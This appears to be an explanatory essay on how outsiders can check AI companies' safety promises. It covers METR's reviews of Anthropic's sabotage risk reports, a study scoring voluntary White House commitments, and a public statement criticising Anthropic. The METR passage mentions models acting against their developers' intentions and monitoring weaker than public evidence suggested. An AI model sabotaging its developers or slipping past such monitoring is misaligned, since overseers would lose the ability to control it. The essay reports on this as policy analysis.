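Outside reviewers make it harder for a company to break a promise unnoticed, particularly if they can see what it keeps from the public. Anthropic gave METR, an evaluation group, both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) then reviewed a section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its review and then an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update described.

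On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

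Readers could not have learned this from the public report. The review also helps predict what Anthropic will do, because safety that comes from a model's limitations disappears as models improve. To keep the risk low, the company will have to do more than it has so far, or hold models back. Anthropic gave outsiders some evidence of good faith by sharing unredacted drafts for a critical review, which a company with a lot to hide would have been reluctant to do.

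METR can criticise a decision to release a model but can't block it. The February policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and its public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers have about 30 days to comment, which may be too long to affect a decision in a fast-moving race.

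Companies do not necessarily keep promises more reliably when they make them to a government. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied 16 companies that had agreed in 2023 or 2024 to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest, at 13%.

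The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they didn't find enough public evidence, so a company could score zero even if it protected its weights, and it may have had good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. The low scores mean that outsiders could not tell who had kept this promise, because the White House had created no way to monitor the companies and had not asked them to publish proof.

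Release conditions have the same weakness unless they specify what evidence would show a breach. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to the company making them, and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months later. A promise to delay a model "until it is safe" is too vague to meet this standard. A company could meet it by promising to delay the model until a named outside group has spent 1,000 hours trying and failing to defeat its safeguards, though the company would also have to promise not to rewrite that condition in the meantime.

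### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic's record on promises became a public controversy on November 18, 2026, the day before its shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety image to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

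Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include safety researchers, critics who think the field exaggerates AI's dangers, and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement here is weaker evidence about Anthropic's caution than the length of the list suggests, because an accelerationist who signs is unlikely to be complaining that Anthropic releases models too soon. Some signatories also work for Anthropic's competitors. In Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the organisers object to a gap between the company's image and its conduct, which people can dislike for opposite reasons.

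Anthropic has been accused of "quietly" weakening its pledges. It did weaken them, by dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. "Quietly" is less fair to the February rewrite, which the company explained in a long public post on the day it took effect. The word better describes the May 2025 change, which amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered one group of attackers.

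The lobbying charge could be more damaging, because a company that says it can't hold back alone ought to welcome laws that hold everyone back. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend an AI safety bill, including by removing the state's power to act before harm occurred. It later told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This episode could reflect a cautious company's objection to a badly designed law or a careless company's objection to any law that would slow it down.

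Anthropic justifies racing to build what it fears with the argument it made in February, that a careful developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the lead to others. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the training delay and cited revenue the company had given up in the past. The delay is some evidence against the claim that Anthropic only races, but it doesn't restore the pledge, because the company chose the delay itself and can choose differently next time.

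Anthropic's defenders believe it is more cautious than its rivals, while the signatories say it is not safe. Both claims could be true, so evidence that Anthropic gives up more profit than OpenAI or Google would support its defenders without refuting the signatories' statement.
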